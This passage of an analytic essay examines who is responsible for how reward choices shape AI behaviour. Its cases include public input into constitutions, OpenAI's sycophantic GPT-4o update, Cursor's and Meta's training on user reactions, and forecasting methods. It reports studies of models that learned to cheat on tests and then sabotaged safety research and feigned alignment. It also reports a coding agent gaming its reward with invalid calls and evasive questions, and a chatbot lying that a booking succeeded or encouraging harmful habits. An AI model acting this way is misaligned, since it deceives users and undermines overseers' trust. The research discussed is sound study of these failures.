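Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people act on it. With many learning agents, this can happen too fast for a regulator to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value.

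A public vote on the reward alone would leave a lot undecided. Residents could vote for a reward that counts people and still gain little if the engineers had installed sensors that detect only vehicles.

### Matching feedback to branches of law

Gilbert and colleagues also pair each of their three kinds of feedback with a branch of law. Control feedback, in which the system reacts to its current situation, goes with antitrust law, which limits the power of dominant firms. Behaviour feedback, in which results change the system's policy, goes with liability. Exogenous feedback, which passes through the outside world, goes with administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions.

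The antitrust pairing is the loosest. It likens a system that controls its environment to a firm that controls a market, but a thermostat has control feedback and no market power. The main worry about the fleet is its size. The suggested remedy is still useful. The law could treat a fleet beyond a certain size as a common carrier, like a railway, which has to serve everyone on fair terms.

Liability is better suited to behaviour feedback, since a court may have to ask who could have foreseen a habit the system learned. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a fleet that learns to game the traffic lights in a residential area. The designers may be at fault for not recording the behaviour, the city's planners for approving the fleet despite a recorded risk, or the fleet's managers for hiding the record. But liability can also cover effects on the outside world, as in their example of a claim against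 a fleet that lowers house prices.

The administrative pairing is convincing when a public body hands over part of its work. A city that lets a company's system run its traffic lights should have to give reasons for what the system does, and better reasons when more is at stake. The white paper also takes up a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to hold such systems to the constitutional limits that bind governments. Courts would ask whether the company performs a traditional function of government, whether the state pushed it to act, and how closely the company and the state work together. None of this would apply to a companion chatbot that changes how people treat their friends, because no public body is involved.

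Administrative law comes closest of the three branches to giving residents a say in choosing the reward, because agencies often have to consult the public before they make a rule. Antitrust and liability law mostly deal with a company after it has chosen the reward.

### Aligned with the operator or with society

A system can do what its operator wants and still harm other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take into account everyone it affects. In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data because he wants to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so it doesn't do what Ted wanted. In another, Mark's recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network. Mark learns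 that it is increasing political polarisation but doesn't change it.

Better engineering could help Ted. Mark's system already does what Mark wants, so the pressure to change it has to come from outside, for example from laws, social norms or markets.

Perfect social alignment would require a complete ranking of outcomes by how good they are for society. Korinek and Balwit think such a ranking is unattainable and settle for a partial one. At the junction, a third plan that shortened everyone's wait would clearly be better than both A and B, and engineers can look for one. But there may be no agreed ranking of A and B themselves.

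In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz call this kind of situation normative indeterminacy and argue that technical methods cannot resolve it. They want developers to recognise such cases and give the people affected a way to provide feedback at each major stage of development. For the junction, engineers could consult residents before deciding what the sensors will count, before setting the reward, and after a trial.

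AI companies have mostly chosen direct alignment within limits. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models give priority to instructions from OpenAI, then deployers, then users, with fixed rules against serious harm. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a similar ranking in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. People who give the model no instructions, such as the wider public in Mark's case, are in neither ranking. They depend on the company's own rules, so it matters who writes them.

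### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or meaningless, which left 275.

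Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This "group-aware consensus" stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants. If 98% of that group and 40% of the other group agree with a statement, 92% of participants agree overall, but the statement scores 0.39. A statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, and the resulting cut-off was about 0.72.

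Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives examples of statements that its method left out. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. So the method found what people already agreed on and dropped the conflicts, which are the cases where Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz think public input is most needed.

Anthropic trained two small models in the same way, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The two documents overlapped by about half. During each model's training, another model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle from its constitution, and those judgements supplied the reward. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability, and did equally well at language and mathematics. People who talked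 to both models found them equally helpful and harmless.

Anthropic's engineers still made important decisions, including how much harmlessness should count in the reward, which no participant had voted on. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for harmful remarks they had never made, because harmlessness counted for too much. The engineers reduced its weight, and the company said the weighting mattered much more than it had expected.

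Two years later, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices for OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that it had understood them.

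This exercise directly changed the Model Spec, which OpenAI trains its models to follow, but its effect on the models is less clear. OpenAI says that training can lag behind updates to the document, and it did not compare models trained with and without the public's changes.

Companies also consult selected experts. More than a dozen outside reviewers, including a judge and a Vatican official, commented on Claude's current constitution, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic does not present the document as "flowing from the governed". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Austin objects more generally that a handful of executives and officials are making such decisions without political accountability.

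### Who takes part, and how they could decide

Deciding who counts as affected is hard. A survey on the pavement at the junction would miss commuters from outside the city and people who would walk if the waits were shorter, though both groups are affected. Anthropic accepted only participants who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it, because people in unscreened pilots had been confused. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both rules excluded people whom chatbots may affect. Huang and colleagues accept that no sample represents everyone and say that organisers should state which public they have chosen. Even an imperfect sample is likely to include more points of view than a company's staff.

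Participants may also disagree in a way that voting can't settle. Suppose there is a third plan, C, and equal numbers of drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians vote. Drivers rank the plans A, B, C; bus passengers rank them B, C, A; and pedestrians rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. Huang and colleagues hope people will accept a result they dislike if the procedure was fair. A chatbot can also avoid some conflicts by offering different settings to different users, but a junction can run only one plan at a time.

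Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough to make these decisions. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from a pool of drafts. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts. Members would only compare finished drafts, and a government agency would test how models trained on each one behave. Those tests seem essential because, as with the apologising models, training on a sensible document can produce a bad chatbot.

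Frazier's council members would serve two-year terms, a slow cycle for a developer that updates its product every few hours. They could still set limits in advance, such as a maximum weight for thumbs-up ratings, and let the developer make changes within them. Frazier would also let the agency recall the council if AI capabilities outgrew a constitution. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests using AI to gather and combine public opinion on a much larger scale. This would save time, but OpenAI warns that automated steps are harder for people to interpret and may make the result less legitimate.

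Interest groups are harder to keep out. Random selection helps, because a lobbyist cannot know in advance whom to persuade. But somebody has to write the briefing, and Frazier would have experts from industry and government compile it. Members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit a constitution, which favours organised groups. In the two company exercises, the developer or its partner chose the opening statements or prompts, and the developer decided what to do with the results. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would be harder to capture, but it would need some way to make companies follow its decisions. Frazier's method, federal contracts, depends on a national government.

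### Whether taking part makes the public responsible

People who took part in these exercises bear little blame. Blame requires knowledge and control, and OpenAI's participants ranked sample answers without seeing the rules derived from them. A member of Frazier's council would have more knowledge and more control. If the council chose a constitution even though tests had shown that it made models flatter their users, and users came to harm, those users could reasonably ask the members to explain the choice, as voters can ask a city councillor.

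Involving affected people would not make the developer less responsible. It would still have set the weights, run the tests and released the model, and it could have told the council about problems it found later. The public's role in choosing the reward would be a poor excuse for a company that had picked the options and kept the final decision.

A vote is also different from consent. A pedestrian who voted against plan A has not agreed to accept its burdens, and neither has a pedestrian whom nobody asked.

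## What developers can foresee and trace

It is fair to blame whoever chooses a reward, whether a company or a citizens' council, only for results they could have foreseen. Matthias says nobody can predict what a learning system will do in a particular situation. Hilbert says a developer need only have foreseen the kind of harm to be responsible for it. They can both be right, because a developer can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict the particular action that causes it.

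Suppose a chatbot praises a resident's plan for a bakery, and she loses her savings. To predict that act, the developer would have had to know before the update that the chatbot would praise this particular plan. Predicting the type of failure would only have required knowing that the update would make the chatbot praise more weak plans, and ideally how many more. Engineers trace the cause afterwards by working out which reward or other change led to the praise.

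Matthias's argument concerns whether developers can predict a system's particular acts, but negligence usually depends on whether they could have foreseen the type of harm. If the resident asks for an explanation, the developer has to trace the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

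The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The extra weight on clicks had a similar effect in the earlier weighting example.

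Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, or flattering users, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and launched the update. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

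Nobody could have predicted the individual acts. OpenAI did not know who would ask for advice that weekend or what they would say.

OpenAI could have foreseen the type of failure, however. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but the company prioritized performance metrics. If so, the testers named the failure before it happened. Even by OpenAI's account, the company knew about this kind of failure and released the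 update without testing for it.

The size of the effect was harder to predict, because each change had looked fine on its own. But OpenAI did not need to predict it from the reward, because it could have measured how often the finished model flattered people, much as the company in the specimen Reward Report did with its 500 weak business plans.

OpenAI traced the shift to the update but was less sure which of the changes in it were responsible. It initially thought that each change may have contributed and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. To separate the effects of three changes, engineers would have to train and compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination, because changes that are harmless alone may do harm together. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

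OpenAI accepted responsibility despite this uncertainty. It called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote of users' feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, so overruling its testers again will be harder to excuse.

That admission covers one update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Other versions of GPT-4o remained available, apart from a short break, until February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a California judge has consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, at least one of whom killed another person. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that claimants say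 GPT-4o's dangers were foreseeable. OpenAI can still dispute what caused each death or injury, but it can hardly argue that it was unaware of the danger in cases where the harm came after May 2025, when it published its account.

### When cheating in training spreads

GPT-4o's flattery was close to what the new signal rewarded. Other side effects have much less to do with the reward. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

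In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Most of the training runs lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

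Jose and Stastny then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, so that the firm would give its AI trading program a bigger role. Only the models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than before.

A short addition to the training instructions, saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, made a large difference. The models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. The reward was the same with or without the addition, so a developer who looked only at the reward could not have predicted the difference.

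Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, so the remedy seemed to work, but once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its runs had misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

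Results also vary between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent, and telling the models that cheating was acceptable had no measurable benefit. Developers can now foresee that rewarding cheating may make a model behave worse in general, but not yet how much worse or whether a particular remedy will help.

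It is difficult to foresee what a model will learn, partly because it can pick up any feature that tends to accompany the rewarded behaviour, as the agent that went to the coin's old location did. According to *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which feature it picks up depends on the training data and the model's existing tendencies. Reading the data may not help much. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading AI models could reliably predict unintended behaviour from training data.

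### Forecasting what a new reward will do

Early experiments gave little reason to expect good forecasts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. In one traffic simulation, the aim was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller models let a car merge onto a motorway. Larger models stopped the car before it could merge, so the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

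In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed abruptly in this way as the models grew, and the change was hard to predict from the trend among smaller models. Four of the flawed rewards did not lower performance on the true goal, even though the researchers had put in every flaw on purpose. Developers therefore cannot predict that a reward will do harm just from knowing that it is flawed.

Researchers can now do better when they know which behaviour to look for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, test a method that a developer can use before retraining. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current model and scores them with both the old reward and the new one. If answers with a certain feature gain more than the others, that feature should become more common:

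$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)\right]$$

Here $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in an answer, $\Delta s_k$ is the predicted change in the feature's average amount, and $\Delta r$ is the change in the answer's score. $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance between $f_k$ and $\Delta r$ among answers to prompt $x$, which is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have larger score increases. $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts, and $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the model.

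In the weighting example, raising the weight on thumbs-up from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.04 to the flattering reply's score and subtracts 0.04 from the candid reply's. If half of the chatbot's current replies flatter, the covariance is 0.02, and the method predicts more flattery. If only one reply in a hundred flatters, the covariance is about 0.0008, so the predicted rise is 25 times smaller. If none of the sampled replies flatters, the method predicts no change, however much the new reward favours flattery.

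To test the method, Wang and colleagues made eight copies of a reward model, altered to value features such as headings, lists and closing summaries more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs on a small language model. Twenty forecasts pointed in the same direction for every starting model, and all twenty were right. With one constant fitted for each feature, the forecasts explained 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length. When the researchers tried three real replacements for the reward model, with the constants fixed beforehand, the forecasts explained 66%.

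These figures exclude the two altered rewards that went most obviously wrong, under a rule Wang and colleagues had set in advance. With those rewards, answers kept getting longer until 48% of them reached the length limit in one case and 30% in the other.

They also tried to forecast a general loss of quality, measured as the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges. This is closer to what a developer needs, because it doesn't require guessing which feature will cause trouble. Early in training, the forecast ranked the remaining six altered rewards almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The actual ranking at about step 25 had also largely reversed by then, so a short trial run would have misled a developer too. The three real replacements kept their order, so the reversal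 may be less of a problem for ordinary upgrades.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when cheating will take over a training run, which they define as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers cheat. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict this onset for a larger model under eight training plans. The simulator's estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates based on five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, because runs of the same plan can differ a lot by chance. The simulator also helped them find an order for the training tasks that nearly doubled the time before cheating took over.

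Deng and colleagues knew which loopholes their models could exploit and had a detector for them. A developer can likewise know about flattery and detect it, but can't do this for a failure that nobody has thought of. *PoEM* (2026) describes a way to preview, without any training, what a candidate reward would do, but reports no tests of the method on unintended effects.

### Forecasting how a finished model will behave

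A developer that cannot predict the effects of a reward can still examine the trained model before releasing it. OpenAI has tried to forecast how often new models will misbehave in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It starts with recent conversations between users and an older model. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model counts the failures.

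OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. Its forecasts for several models in the GPT-5 series had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, simulating deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

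The results for GPT-5.4 were weaker. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would not change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

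The method can also find failures that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and researchers who later applied the method to that model concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure in one of every ten million would still happen about 100 times a day. The method also assesses one reply at a time, so it could miss a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several months.

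### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. This did not seem especially alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of goblins had become much more common.

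ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest. Engineers then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

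OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but mentions of goblins became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training probably spread the habit, because some of the model's own answers became examples for it to imitate.

No reasonable developer would have foreseen goblins as a risk of rewarding playfulness, but OpenAI could identify one reward as the most likely cause. The evidence for this is strong, although OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without that reward. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the type of failure but was unsure which change had caused it.

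Several things made the cause easier to find. OpenAI had the model's answers from training, could look at each reward signal separately, and knew which personality users had chosen. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than flattery, because recognising flattery takes a judgement about every answer. Someone outside the company could have noticed the goblins but would have struggled to show where they came from.

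OpenAI was also slow to find the cause. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions. A harmful habit could likewise have affected users for months.

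### Forecasts lodged before release

Matthias is still right that nobody can predict a chatbot's individual answers. But developers can often foresee a known type of failure and measure it before release, so his argument does not excuse OpenAI for the GPT-4o update. It is stronger for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of.

Hilbert's view fits the GPT-4o update well and the goblins badly. A court could call the goblins foreseeable only by describing them very broadly, perhaps as an odd habit that a reward encouraged by accident.

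Developers could find out how much harm is of a kind they could have named in advance. Before each update, a developer could file a forecast with an outside body. The forecast would identify the checkpoint, list narrowly defined failures and give an expected range for the rate of each. After release, the outside body would measure those rates in real use. Auditors who had not seen the list would also search for serious failures of any kind.

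OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 nearly met this standard. The researchers finalized them before looking at the results from real use, but after making an improvement to their method that came too late for the release.

Suppose the auditors found 50 serious failures in a year. If 45 were kinds the developer had listed, and the predicted rates were roughly right, the developer could have foreseen most of the harm. If 30 were kinds no developer had listed, Matthias's argument would apply to much more than individual answers. The result might differ between a coding assistant and a companion chatbot, so each would need its own test.

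It would help if a developer filed one forecast before training and another before release. The first would show what the developer could foresee when it chose the reward, and the second would show what it knew when it decided to release the model. A developer could be careful about one of these decisions and careless about the other.

Developers might try to game the test by listing thousands of failures or using vague categories such as "harmful advice". The outside body could reject vague entries and score every predicted rate, so padding the list with guesses would lower the developer's score. It could also compare the forecasts with a prediction that nothing would change.

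A developer might leave a risk out of its forecast so that it could later claim ignorance. Other developers' forecasts would make that claim harder to defend. If three makers of companion chatbots had listed emotional dependence as a likely failure, a fourth could not credibly say that nobody could have foreseen it.

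## Who controls the objective when users' reactions are the reward

A developer whose forecasts were accurate might still deny that it controlled the objective and blame its users, because the system learned to do what they approved of. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that Meta trained on heart emojis, and says this kind of reward signal is "defined by users, not by researchers". The paper uses the phrase to explain why the signal's effects are hard to interpret, but a company could use it as a defence.

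The defence treats four separate powers as one: choosing which reactions count, deciding how much weight each one gets, supplying the reactions, and approving the release of the retrained model. Users normally have only the power to supply reactions.

Cursor Tab offers a simple example. Programmers accept its suggested edits by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

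$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when $p$ is above 25%. If the rewards were 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the same behaviour from programmers would have trained a product that shows suggestions much less often. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but programmers still control how often they accept a suggestion, while Cursor decides how that affects the reward.

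People can also refuse to supply reactions. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on users' prompts and editing actions unless they turn on Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that this mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off, so an employer can decide whether its staff help train the model. Anthropic lets consumers choose, and it does not train on what commercial customers send to its coding tool unless they opt in. Opting out protects a person's data, but it does not change the reward, and it gives everyone else's reactions more influence.

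Some people may supply a training signal without rating anything. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training on raw conversations, in which a follow-up message can show that the previous answer was wrong. With this method, someone who types "no, I meant the other file" would be training the model. Data from one company's product can also be used to train a model developed with another company. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with Cursor's agents.

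### Live training at Cursor

Composer, the coding agent that Cursor updates as often as every five hours, also learns from users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that, in tests comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are fairly close to what programmers want, although an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed the bug in it.

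Composer also learned two ways to cheat. One involved tool calls, which it often has to make, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

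Users wanted neither habit, and they could not have corrected the broken calls by reacting differently, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor's choice of what to count caused the problem, and the company fixed it by changing what it counted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because people who are trying to get work done will complain, so each attempt works like a bug report. That is plausible for programmers, who can see that an agent keeps asking questions instead of writing code, but less so for someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery. Compton and Nagendran (2026) point out in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* that people may prefer an agreeable answer that does them no good.

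### Reviewing 33 releases a week

A five-hour cycle allows at most 33 releases a week. Before each one, Cursor runs automated tests, including its own coding benchmark, and releases the checkpoint if the results show no significant decline.

Suppose Cursor also wanted a person to review every checkpoint. Spending five hours on each would take 165 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. At two minutes per coding session, a reviewer could read 150 sessions per checkpoint. A fault that appeared in 1% of sessions would be missed about 22% of the time, and a fault in one session per thousand would be missed 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 sessions per checkpoint, which would take more than 80 full-time reviewers.

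Review would also slow training, which needs users' reactions to the latest version. A five-hour review would double the length of each training cycle.

It would be more practical for people to approve every change to the reward or the tests, read a sample of sessions each day, and keep the power to restore an earlier checkpoint. Automated tests would still determine most releases. But by setting up that system, managers would have approved those releases in advance, and they could fairly be asked why they thought the tests were good enough.

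### The reactions Meta kept

Meta had more time to review the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions that Meta built between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. Before each update, the model had to pass automated checks and a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour.

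The aim was to increase engagement. Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users, and seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much they used them if they used them at all.

Users' reactions played only a small part in the reward. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers and picked the more engaging one. Meta also tried to learn from five things users did: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. It kept only continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to help select answers as training examples.

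Nie and colleagues found several problems with rewarding users' reactions directly. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model could earn approval through flattery. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question before it, which favoured long answers over useful questions. Because the mix of positive and negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, a reward model could score the activity instead of the answer.

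Relying on annotators did not prevent every failure. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version higher than the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released that version, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The company concluded that it had trained the model too hard on an unreliable score, and decided that later versions should win less than 65% of these comparisons.

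Users also influenced the model in ways that bypassed the reward, so a developer can fully control the reward and still train a model into habits it never meant to reward. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that they could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on.

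The seven-day tests gave users another kind of influence, since their behaviour helped show which versions were succeeding. But Meta had decided that success meant engagement. No one can tell from a week of usage figures whether a lonely person who talks to a character 19% more will be better off in six months.

### A heart as a reward

Han and colleagues trained another Meta product, its general chatbot, directly on users' reactions. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but they do so for only about one in a thousand.

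The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would stay. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

They then trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to help decide which versions to release, but they warned against using it alone because it mainly reflected a positive tone. They wanted separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and whether the chatbot followed instructions. Their predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

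Finally, they trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user was still typing. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

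These results suggest that users did not define the signal. Users decided which messages got hearts, but the researchers chose hearts over other reactions, raised their share of the training examples from about 0.1% to 10%, and set the weight. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, so the differences between the rows came from the company's choice of weight.

Users also did not have an equal say. Hearts were most common in a few kinds of conversation, including those in which people bonded with the chatbot. Someone who used it only to check facts would have had little influence on its tone but would have gotten the same cheerful replies.

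### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that, at least in simulation, a model could earn approval in much more harmful ways than by saying goodbye. They took a small language model that already had safety training and simulated its users with other models. After each round of conversations, they retrained the small model on the conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

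In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and gave a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some gave high ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

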